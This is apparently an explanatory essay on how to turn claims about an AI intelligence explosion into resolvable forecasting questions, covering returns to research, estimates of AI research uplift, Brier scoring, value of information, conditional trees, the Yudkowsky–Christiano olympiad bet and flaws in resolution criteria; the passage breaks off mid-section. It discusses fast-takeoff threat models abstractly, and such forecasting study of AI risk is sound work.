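# Turning Claims About an Intelligence Explosion into Resolvable Forecasting Questions

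## What an intelligence explosion claim says and what a forecasting question needs

An intelligence explosion is a hypothesized, self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI systems that do AI research. People who expect one and people who don't often state their views in terms that no later event could prove right or wrong. A forecasting question avoids this problem by asking about a future event and setting rules in advance for deciding the answer. Forecasters assign probabilities to the possible answers and get a score once the answer is known.

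### Good's argument and its modern form

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the argument to I. J. Good, a mathematician who worked alongside Alan Turing. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

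Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the argument relies on repetition, with each system building a successor that is better at building than it is. Good nearly says this in the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, where he expects ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones. But repetition alone doesn't guarantee an explosion, so Good's claim that one would "unquestionably" follow was too strong. Each machine might improve on its predecessor by less than the last one did, until the gains become negligible, and nothing in the premises rules that out.

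Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century and that it would lead to an intelligence explosion (quoted in organism.earth's collection *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). The century ended without the machine, so the first half of this forecast failed. The second half is still open because it was about what would happen once the machine existed. It corresponds to what forecasters call a conditional question, which is about how likely one event is if another happens.

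The modern version of the claim requires only AI systems that can take over the work of AI research, not a machine that beats people at everything. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they act as extra researchers and produce better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. A leading company employs thousands of researchers today. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at about today's running costs, one company's existing computers could run the equivalent of millions.

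Whether this speeds up or fades depends on how fast good ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues express the balance between the growing research workforce and this growing difficulty as a number, *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress fades if *r* is below 1, continues at a steady rate if it is exactly 1, and accelerates for as long as it is above 1. They cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If those values held after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Those are strong assumptions. The estimates rest on limited data, and Chan and colleagues list other things that could slow progress: too little computing power for experiments, too little training data, tasks that resist automation, and training runs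 that take months.

Recursive self-improvement is the loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, which then improve their successors. Research automation means AI systems replacing some or all of the human work in AI research and development. Partial automation has been around for years. Ord's examples include AI systems that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices and AI systems that help write the code for new ones. Automation can be too limited to produce recursive self-improvement, which can itself occur without causing an intelligence explosion.

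"Explosion" can also refer to several shapes of growth. In the models that economists favor, AI capability grows at a rate proportional to some power of its current level, and any power above one makes it reach infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that other growth laws eventually outrun every exponential but stay finite at every date. For instance, if capability *A* grows at the rate *A* log *A*, it grows as an exponential of an exponential. Ord is also unsure whether anyone in the field thinks real progress would go to infinity. A question writer therefore only needs to ask whether some finite level of progress arrives by some date. Ord adds that several recent models track how efficiently AI systems run but not how intelligent they are, so the quantity that is supposed to explode also varies from one model to the next.

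### The same words for different predictions

Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, charted the terms that writers have used for this family of ideas since Good, and found that most were coined once and never reused. Even the terms that were reused don't have fixed meanings. Axios used "recursive self-improvement" in *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (January 2026) to mean models that keep learning after their developers have finished training them. In *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (June 2026), it used the term to mean AI systems that build, test and improve themselves. Ord uses it for anything from slight AI help with research to full automation, including cases that come to nothing. The claim that recursive self-improvement "has begun" could therefore be true under one of these definitions and false under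 another.

People use the term "intelligence explosion" for claims about a capability, the speed of AI progress, and an effect on the world. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, predicted a capability in May 2026, giving a 60% probability to "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 (reported in Lermen, 2026). Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion by its speed, as AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe an effect on the world in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, arguing that advanced AI will likely drive a century of technological development in less than a decade.

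These events need not happen together. If AI systems do all the research at one company by the end of 2028, Clark's event has happened. But if experiments turn out to need ever more computing power, progress may continue at roughly its old pace, and then Chan and colleagues' event has not happened. Even if AI capabilities do advance rapidly, new drugs and particle physics will still need slow, expensive experiments, as MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge, and Chan and colleagues allow that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much. Someone could therefore give the three predictions probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% without contradicting themselves. If asked for "the probability of an intelligence explosion", that person could give any of the three numbers.

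Forecasts of when an intelligence explosion will happen have the same problem. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists six events that people have in mind when they give a date, including the arrival of a system with particular capabilities, an impact in the physical world, humans dropping out of AI research, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Mowshowitz adds that recursive self-improvement has no single starting moment, though there may be a point at which it has clearly begun in earnest.

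The confidence attached to a claim can also change when someone else reports it. Chan and colleagues wrote that automation *could* set off an explosion. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reported them as saying that it *will*, but added further down that they think it far from certain. Their level of confidence would have been easier to report accurately if they had given a probability.

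### The parts of a question

"Will there be an intelligence explosion by 2030?" sets a deadline but fails the clairvoyance test, which Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* credit to the political scientist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who could see the future could say definitively whether the event happened. Here, a clairvoyant would first have to ask what "intelligence explosion" means. In such cases, the guidelines advise asking several narrower questions instead. For example, they replace "Will the US decline as a world power?" with questions about the country's place in the GDP rankings, the dollar's reserve status and the size of the public debt.

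A usable question has an event, a time window, resolution criteria, a resolver and a rule for unclear cases. Clark's statement illustrates the purpose of each part.

- The event is the thing that either happens or doesn't. "No-human-involved AI R&D" leaves a lot open. Is one project enough, or must it be a company's whole research program? Is a manager who approves the computing budget "involved"? And does it count if AI systems *could* do the work alone while the company keeps people in the loop for safety?
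- The time window is the stretch in which the event has to fall. "By the end of 2028" becomes "before January 1, 2029", with a time zone. A question also needs a closing date, after which nobody can change a forecast.
- The resolution criteria are the written rules that say which observations make the answer yes, no or a given number. They usually contain an operationalization, a stated observable event or measurement that stands in for the vague concept. For Clark's event it might be a company's public statement that no employee wrote or reviewed code for a released model. That is checkable, but it isn't quite what Clark said.
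- The resolver is the person, panel, publication or dataset that settles the question. On Metaculus only the site's administrators do this, and the guidelines warn that they will normally reject a question that would take them more than about 15 minutes to settle.
- The rule for unclear cases covers what happens when the criteria don't fit the facts. Metaculus separates two situations. A question resolves as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, say because the company never comments. The administrators annul it when the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has collapsed. Neither kind gets a score.

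Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, and its administrators follow the written text wherever they can. If two careful readers interpret that text differently, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own, and the average of their forecasts won't mean much.

Questions also differ in the kind of answer they take. A binary question resolves yes or no. For example, a question about whether US unemployment would stay above 5% through November 2021 resolved no. A numeric question resolves to a value, such as the 395,000 average weekly jobless claims for July 2021, and forecasters spread their probability over a range of values. A date question resolves to a date, and forecasters spread their probability over a range of dates. Date questions need particular care here because an intelligence explosion may never happen. When a Metaculus question about the first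 flight of a SpaceX booster reached its last allowed date, March 29, 2022, without a flight, it resolved as "after" that date. For an intelligence explosion, "after the last date" would cover both people who expect it late and people who expect it never, and a median date alone doesn't show how many of each there are.

### Where people forecast

Metaculus collects probabilities directly from its users and publishes their median, giving more weight to recent forecasts. Manifold is a play-money prediction market where users trade shares in an outcome, and the person who wrote a question usually settles it. Kalshi and Polymarket are real-money markets where the price of a bet serves as the crowd's probability (Dardaman and Gupta, 2023, *Asking Better Questions*). Expert panels ask chosen specialists a fixed list of questions and publish the spread of their answers. Superforecaster groups draw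 on people with top records in scored tournaments. The name comes from a four-year competition run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, in which Tetlock and Barbara Mellers picked the best 2% of their volunteers and put them to work in teams.

How to interpret a forecast depends on where it comes from. A specialist on a panel may know the field well but have no record of scored forecasts. In a real-money prediction market, the price on a distant event partly reflects what traders could earn elsewhere while their money is tied up.

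### Scoring, and why one result says little

The usual score for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happened, a forecast of 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and a forecast of 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16.

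| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Because the error is squared, shading your forecast to sound bold or prudent makes your expected score worse. If you believe the chance is *p* and report *f*, your expected score is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which is lowest when *f* equals *p*. A forecast has to be a number to be scored this way. Good's "more probable than not" would have scored 0.26 if it meant 51%, and 0.81 if it meant 90%.

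The scores of 0.64 and 0.16 on a single question don't show that the second forecaster is better. If the event had a 20% chance of happening, the first forecaster was exactly right and the second was far off, yet the second would still score better one time in five. Over twenty independent questions of the same kind, the second forecaster would win only about one time in a hundred. This is why Metaculus treats scores as a measure of skill only when they cover many forecasts, on different topics, over a long time.

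The outcomes of twenty questions about AI progress in 2027 are correlated, so the questions amount to fewer than twenty independent tests of a forecaster. If one training method works unexpectedly well, most of the outcomes will shift together, and anyone who was optimistic will score well on all of those questions at once. A good score on such a batch is better evidence of skill than one correct forecast, but probably much weaker evidence than twenty independent ones.

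### Why this subject is hard

Forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened, but an intelligence explosion has no precedent. Earlier technologies also had feedback loops, such as better chips running better chip-design tools, but people still did most of the work. The present evidence is also ambiguous. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes some observers who see today's use of AI in AI research as the early stages of Good's loop, and others who see it as more like the move from paper to spreadsheets. Measuring how much researchers use AI won't settle the disagreement, because both groups expect that use to increase.

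A few companies also hold much of the evidence. They use new systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation could happen without outsiders seeing it. Some companies voluntarily publish figures, but these are incomplete and uneven. Outside evaluators who are given access can't always publish what they saw. When METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, estimated in November 2026 that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence, according to Salvaggio. A resolver who relies on public sources could therefore have to resolve the most important questions as "Ambiguous."

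A forecasting question also needs to resolve quickly enough to be useful. If a year's progress at today's pace took five weeks, a dataset released every three months would miss about two and a half years' worth of progress between releases. A panel that meets once a year would be far too slow. Chan and colleagues think the opportunity to act may end once an explosion begins, so even a well-written question could resolve too late for anyone to use the answer if it resolves only when the explosion is obvious to everyone.

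## Breaking the claim into parts and choosing which to ask about

The claim that AI will cause an intelligence explosion contains at least six propositions, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the next.

1. AI systems do a large share of the tasks in AI research.
2. Researchers get more done per day because of it. The factor by which they speed up is the labor uplift.
3. Software progress quickens, so the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls faster than it used to.
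4. Overall AI progress quickens, counting growth in computing power as well as better software.
5. The gain feeds back strongly enough that progress keeps accelerating without extra people or chips.
6. The acceleration lasts until AI systems far exceed human ability.

Someone who gives each of the six propositions an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all six together about a 26% chance. Multiplying unconditional probabilities instead would give too low a number, because faster software progress, for example, is much more likely if AI has already sped researchers up tenfold.

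### How one proposition can hold while the next fails

AI systems can take over many tasks without speeding researchers up much, because the remaining tasks take as long as before. METR (2026) models research output as a Cobb-Douglas function, code^β × other work^(1−β), where β is the share of working time spent on code. If a researcher who codes half the time produces eight times as much code with AI but does everything else at the old speed, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. An eightfold rise in code is realistic. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure of roughly that increase in lines merged per engineer per day between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

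Faster researchers still have to test their ideas on computers. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress*, a set of interviews about a future with abundant AI labor, most of the AI researchers named the run time of experiments as the main constraint. One said experiments were already waiting in a queue.

Software progress can speed up without much effect on overall progress if the supply of chips slows at the same time. Some algorithms also help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the available training compute. A company in that position could greatly improve its software and then have to wait for hardware to get most of the benefit.

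Overall progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to feedback, such as a burst of spending. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop, partly because a loop that has just become self-amplifying may grow too slowly for anyone to notice. Even a speed-up caused by AI may be what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI reduces the computing power for that process to almost nothing, the total falls by about half, and then the gains stop.

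The acceleration could also stay narrow. AI systems might become superb at optimizing code and at mathematics, where answers are easy to check, but improve slowly at work that is hard to check. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He concedes that GPT-6 is narrow too, but points out that it beats GPT-3 at basically everything. His explanation is that learning algorithms are general. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, to translate text, and it turned out to be good at generating images as well. That is a good reason to expect some spillover, but we can't tell from it how much to expect. A question about superhuman ability therefore needs to specify which tasks it covers.

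### Working back from a doubled pace of progress

The speed-up shrinks at each step from researchers to overall progress, so a modest change in the overall pace implies a large change in what researchers can do. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working, starting from the estimate in METR's investigation of Anthropic that the pace of progress had doubled. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in that investigation.

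The first step converts a speed-up in overall progress into a speed-up in software progress. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add. If software previously supplied half the growth and compute keeps growing at the same rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total growth rate to double (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If software supplied two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra arrives at 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's contribution to it are both uncertain.

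The next step is to convert the software speed-up into an increase in labor. Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute are about equally important, which gives each an exponent of one half in a Cobb-Douglas function. If experiment compute grows no faster than before, labor has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.

The last step accounts for research getting harder as the easy ideas run out. Before AI contributed much, companies offset this by hiring more people and buying more computers. When research speeds up, the difficulty grows faster too, but companies don't hire people any faster, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months the uplift needs to be about 10.

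| Step | Result | What Cotra assumes | If the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall pace to software | 2 to 3 times | The capability index tracks effective compute, AI caused most of the speed-up, and training compute grew at its old rate | If compute growth also rose, software needs a smaller speed-up |
| Software to labor | 4 to 9 times | Labor and experiment compute have equal exponents, and experiment compute grew at its old rate | With an exponent of one third for labor, 8 to 27 times |
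| Labor at the start to labor now | About 10 times | Ideas get harder to find, and hiring continues at its old rate | If ideas stay equally easy to find, 4 to 9 times is still enough |

An exponent of one third is plausible. If companies spend efficiently, an input's exponent equals its share of the cost, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models.

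Cotra notes that the result is close to the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic staff informally report, but the match is only weak support. Cunningham and colleagues think the same company's earlier report of a fourfold uplift was very likely too high, and Cotra's method could have accommodated anything from 4 to well over 10. What the number means also matters for writing a question about it. Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This is more than the gain from replacing each researcher with a team of ten, which would get less than ten times as much done.

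Under the same assumptions, a company could truthfully report any of four very different numbers for the same speedup. Suppose AI lets researchers write 16 times as much code, and coding takes up half their time. They get 4 times as much research done, software progress doubles, and if software supplied half of all progress, the overall pace rises by a factor of 1.5. A forecaster who gives 70% to "AI will speed up AI research fourfold by 2027" needs to know which of these numbers the question refers to.

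### Whether the speed-up sustains itself

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends largely on *r*, the returns to research effort. In a 2025 report for the research organization Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson defined *r* for software as the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

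In the simplest model, AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and doubling the software's efficiency lets twice as many AI systems run. By the definition of *r*, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. Because the workforce has also doubled, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^((1−r)/r), times as long as the last. The table shows how long ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first one took a month.

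| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 85 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 3.3 months |

Small differences in the return have large effects when it is near 1, and the estimates aren't precise enough to show whether the true value is above or below 1. The estimates Chan and colleagues cite are all above 1. Cunningham and colleagues divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, a method that works as long as progress is steady. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. But Cunningham and colleagues also list other estimates of how fast algorithms improve. If research effort triples each year, tenfold yearly improvement in algorithms gives a return of 2.1, and 2.5-fold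 improvement gives 0.8.

### Scarce compute, slow training and the replies

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return to all research inputs, including the computers that run experiments. In an explosion driven by software alone, AI labor grows but the stock of computers doesn't. If labor has an exponent of one half, as Cotra assumes, the return to labor alone is half as large. A return of 1 then becomes an *r* of 0.5, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

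This objection is weaker against the initial jump in speed than against continued acceleration. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that full automation would initially raise the pace of software progress to 2 to 32 times that of 2020–2024, with a median of 8. This estimate already allows for compute bottlenecks, since it draws partly on surveys that asked AI researchers how severe those bottlenecks would be. The Cobb-Douglas arithmetic gives a similar result. Going from thousands of researchers to millions multiplies labor by a thousand, and the square root of a thousand is about 32. That is an upper limit, because a thousand times as many researchers do much less than a thousand times the work.

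Cobb-Douglas may overstate the effect of adding labor, though, because it assumes that enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. If the two are poor substitutes, compute limits progress no matter how many AI researchers a company runs. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how substitutable they are, using companies' past spending, was inconclusive. As a cheap alternative, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. A forecasting question could use the published result of such a survey.

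There are other replies to the compute objection. Better software can make each AI researcher more capable as well as allowing more of them to run, so the effective workforce may more than double with each doubling of software. More capable AI also brings in revenue that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in an extended version of their model and expect it to be slower than the software loop.

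Training a successor also takes time. Burtsev models the whole development cycle as a delay between an improvement and the better research it leads to, and describes the loop with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. This number compares how much of a gain comes back as further gains with how quickly research is getting harder. If it is above 1, gains grow from one cycle to the next. However much research a company does, the effect of an improvement can't multiply by more than this number in each cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the effect can grow by at most 50% every six months. The loop can only run faster if the cycle gets shorter, and outsiders can partly observe the cycle's length from release dates.

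Scarce data could also be a bottleneck, since much of what counts as algorithmic progress may really be better data. Patel accepts this premise. Patel's study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026 and found that data explained more of the progress than architecture did. But most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and better synthetic data. Machine learning researchers do this work, so AI could take it over. The study covered public datasets used for the first stage of training, so it is weaker evidence about the expensive expert data that companies buy for later stages.

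### What the 2026 economic models add

The 2026 models replace the assumption of full automation with quantities that someone could measure while people still do much of the work. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, progress sustains its own acceleration when the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the return to research, the effect of AI capability on research effort, and the effect of better algorithms on capability. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organization Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. They put the first number at 1 and the third at 6.5, so the second must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

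Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at 9%, using a calibration they describe as very rough. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable uplift. Spreading a fourfold uplift over those 16 points gives 9% per point. A 12-fold uplift would give 15.5%, just above the threshold. But the 12-fold figure from November comes from newer models, so it should be spread over more than 16 points. It also covers only labor, which is one part of research effort. On these numbers the condition probably still fails, though by less than it did in September. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect per point to keep rising.

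Companies copy each other's ideas, hire each other's staff and use each other's tools, so in Burtsev's model the industry as a whole can amplify its own progress even if no single company does. Suppose each improvement at one of two identical companies leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at its rival. Neither company reaches 1 alone, but the total is 1.1. A question about self-sustaining acceleration at one company could therefore correctly resolve "no" while the industry as a whole was sustaining its own acceleration.

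### Conditional questions

Two people can agree on most of the propositions and disagree sharply about one. If both expect AI to write nearly all of a company's code by 2028 and differ only on whether *r* is above 1, a question about code won't help settle who is right. A conditional question can target the step they disagree on, such as "If the pace of progress at a leading AI company reaches twice its 2023–2024 rate by the end of 2027, will it reach four times that rate by the end of 2029?" Someone who expects a one-off spurt should give a low probability even if they are certain that the condition will be met.

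*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends structuring forecasts around conditional questions and setting concrete triggers for revising them. One of its example triggers is AI systems substantially automating more than 50% of AI research, which would require forecasters to revise scenarios with longer timelines. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, used conditional questions in a 2025 pilot study.

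A conditional question is annulled if its condition isn't met, and then nobody learns anything from the forecasts. If the condition has a 5% chance of being met, the effort is wasted 95% of the time. Conditional forecasts also don't show whether the condition causes the outcome. A high probability of rapid progress given heavy AI use might only mean that both tend to happen when there is a lot of investment.

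### Measuring what an answer is worth

The value of information is the amount by which someone expects an answer to reduce their uncertainty about the outcome they really care about. Let *p* be the current probability of that outcome and *q* the probability that the nearer question resolves yes, and let *p*₁ and *p*₀ be the probabilities of the outcome after a yes and after a no. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, use the formula

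VOI = H(*p*) − *q*H(*p*₁) − (1 − *q*)H(*p*₀),

where H(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂(1 − *x*) measures uncertainty. H is 1 at a probability of 50% and falls to 0 at certainty. The four probabilities also have to fit together, because *p* must equal *qp*₁ + (1 − *q*)*p*₀. People who state conditional forecasts off the cuff can easily break this rule.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that progress will be ten times as fast by 2032 and is considering three questions that would resolve by 2028. The numbers are invented.

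| Question | Chance of yes | Forecast after yes | Forecast after no | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI write most of the code at a leading company? | 97% | 20.3% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Does an AI system build its successor with no human help? | 1% | 90% | 19.3% | 2.3% |
| Does the pace of progress double at a leading company? | 50% | 30% | 10% | 6.5% |

A yes on the successor question would change the forecaster's mind by far the most, but the question will almost certainly resolve no, which would change it very little. The code question is closely tied to the explosion, but the forecaster already knows the answer. The pace question is the most useful because its answer is uncertain and either answer would matter.

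### Conditional trees

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a structured method could find such questions. The Forecasting Research Institute team interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction, defined as a world population below 5,000, by 2100. They then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that probability. The team began with events for 2030, 2050 and 2070, but soon let interviewees propose their own years because the preset ones didn't suit people who expected fast progress. The events formed a tree in which each one raised or lowered the probability of the next.

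A separate team turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 resolvable questions. They drafted several versions of each and looked for cases where the criteria would give the wrong answer. They also moved thresholds when a yes or a no looked too certain, because such questions have little value. Eight forecasters, seven of them officially superforecasters, then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their forecast of extinction.

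For comparison, the forecasters also rated the most popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025). Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison were more informative than all ten platform questions. The most informative interview question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, removed 6.3% of the uncertainty about extinction. A question on revenue from deep learning removed 1.7%, and the best platform question removed 0.3%.

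These results support the method more than the particular questions. Eight people did the rating, spending no more than a minute on each snap forecast, and they were fairly skeptical about extinction. They valued questions about concrete harms, while the experts, most of whom were worried about AI, also put weight on capabilities and on whether AI systems share human goals. A question's value therefore depends on who is asking, and it also depends on the final outcome being forecast. Nearly half of the topics in the platform questions concerned the acceleration of AI, compared with about a third in the interview questions. A question about the pace of progress may be of little use for forecasting extinction by 2100 but very useful for forecasting an intelligence explosion by 2032. Nobody has published a comparable set of trees with an intelligence explosion as the final outcome, although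 Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) puts ten questions from the original study to the public.

The method is also expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews that each yield one or two questions. Another option is to start with people who already disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 forecasters and experts with opposing views on AI risk looked for the questions behind their disagreement.

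All these ratings are forecasters' predictions of how they would change their minds, and people may not react as they expect. Dai and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring real reactions. They gave eight language models 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and had each model write one nearer-term question for each Polymarket question. They then compared the original question's market price in the 24 hours before and after the nearer-term question resolved. The best models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline that picked moments at random. More capable models did better, so newer ones may have improved on this. Still, the answer to a question that sounds relevant often doesn't change the market price.

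### The olympiad wager

In November 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two AI safety researchers, argued at length about whether AI would take off suddenly or gradually. Yudkowsky expected a more abrupt change than Christiano did. They looked for something to bet on and settled on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the top contest for secondary school students, by 2025.

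Christiano recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave a probability of 8% to gold and 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem of any of the four contests. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%" but never raised the number, so Christiano later treated it as exactly 16%.

These numbers limit what the bet could show about whose model is better. An observer who trusted both men equally should start at even odds and multiply by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome. After a yes, the ratio of 16% to 8% gives odds of 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favor, or a 67% chance that his model is better. After a no, the ratio of 92% to 84% gives odds of about 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favor, or 52%. Both men thought gold unlikely, so a yes would have surprised even Yudkowsky. If their probabilities had been 80% and 20%, either answer would have moved the odds to 4 to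 1.

Christiano also stated in advance that a gold medal would raise the probability of a "hard takeoff", an abrupt one, from 30% to 50%, and that of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. With the chance of gold at 8%, the hard takeoff update implies that no gold would lower that probability only to about 28%. By the formula above, the answer could be expected to remove a little over 1% of Christiano's uncertainty about a hard takeoff. Writing the updates down was still useful, because it stopped either side from deciding afterwards what the result had meant.

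In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced that experimental language models had each solved five of the six International Math Olympiad problems, just enough for gold. Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying that its model worked in two exam sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. On the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano had promised to concede if there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before July 15, 2025 had fully solved enough problems. The market resolved yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

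Yudkowsky won the bet, which was significant evidence for a hard takeoff according to the updates Christiano had written down. But Christiano had also listed questions on which a gold medal would provide little evidence. It couldn't test how well trends predict progress, because mathematical AI had almost no trend to extrapolate. And few people had invested in the field, so a jump there was little evidence about whether progress is smooth in areas where many companies compete. Neither man had studied the subject closely, and one commenter thought a 2-to-1 update was far too strong. Christiano agreed that observers could reasonably update much less.

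The contest also happened to be uninformative about AI capabilities. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved by then. With different problems, the same systems might have missed gold, or shown much more of what they could do. Christiano had foreseen this too, and expected the chance of gold to depend mostly on whether one of the four contests was unusually easy. A question about the difficulty of the hardest problem solved would have depended less on which problems a single exam happened to include.

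Yudkowsky and Christiano had tried to find a better bet. Yudkowsky offered several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view, including the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but could only think of terms that would pay Yudkowsky right before the end. They also failed to find a clean disagreement in which Yudkowsky made the surprising prediction. Christiano wished for a larger portfolio of bets, which would have helped a great deal if their forecasts had differed enough. For example, if one had forecast 80% and the other 20% on three independent questions, and all three had resolved in the same person's favor, even odds on whose view was right would have moved to 64 to 1.

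## Writing the resolution criteria and choosing who settles them

Even a question that targets the right disagreement can be useless if its wording lets the wrong events count. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide from the forecasting project Parallel Forecast, lists six ways this happens with technical questions about AI, all of which affect questions about an intelligence explosion.

### Six ways a question fails

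A question is ambiguous when a key term has several meanings. "Will recursive self-improvement begin by 2028?" has this problem, as do most questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can do whatever people can. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) examines the nine predictions in this year's State of AI Report by the investor Nathan Benaich. Benaich publicly grades his predictions after a year, and a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them. But the last prediction is just "AGI 2027", with no definition. Lee contrasts it with the forecast of an expert panel that defines AGI as outperforming top-10% experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median date is 2050. Without Benaich's definition, nobody can tell how much of the 23-year gap comes from different expectations about AI and how much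 from different meanings of AGI.

Underspecified criteria cover only the expected case. Suppose a question resolves yes if a leading AI company reports that AI does most of its research. If the company reports that AI writes 95% of its code but people still choose most of the experiments, it's unclear how the question should resolve. Metaculus tells writers to work through such borderline cases in advance and to name a fallback in case the main source stops publishing. The question also needs to define "leading". *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, counts any lab that has done a training run in the last two years using at least 1% as much compute as the largest ever. This definition works as long as labs disclose how much compute they use.

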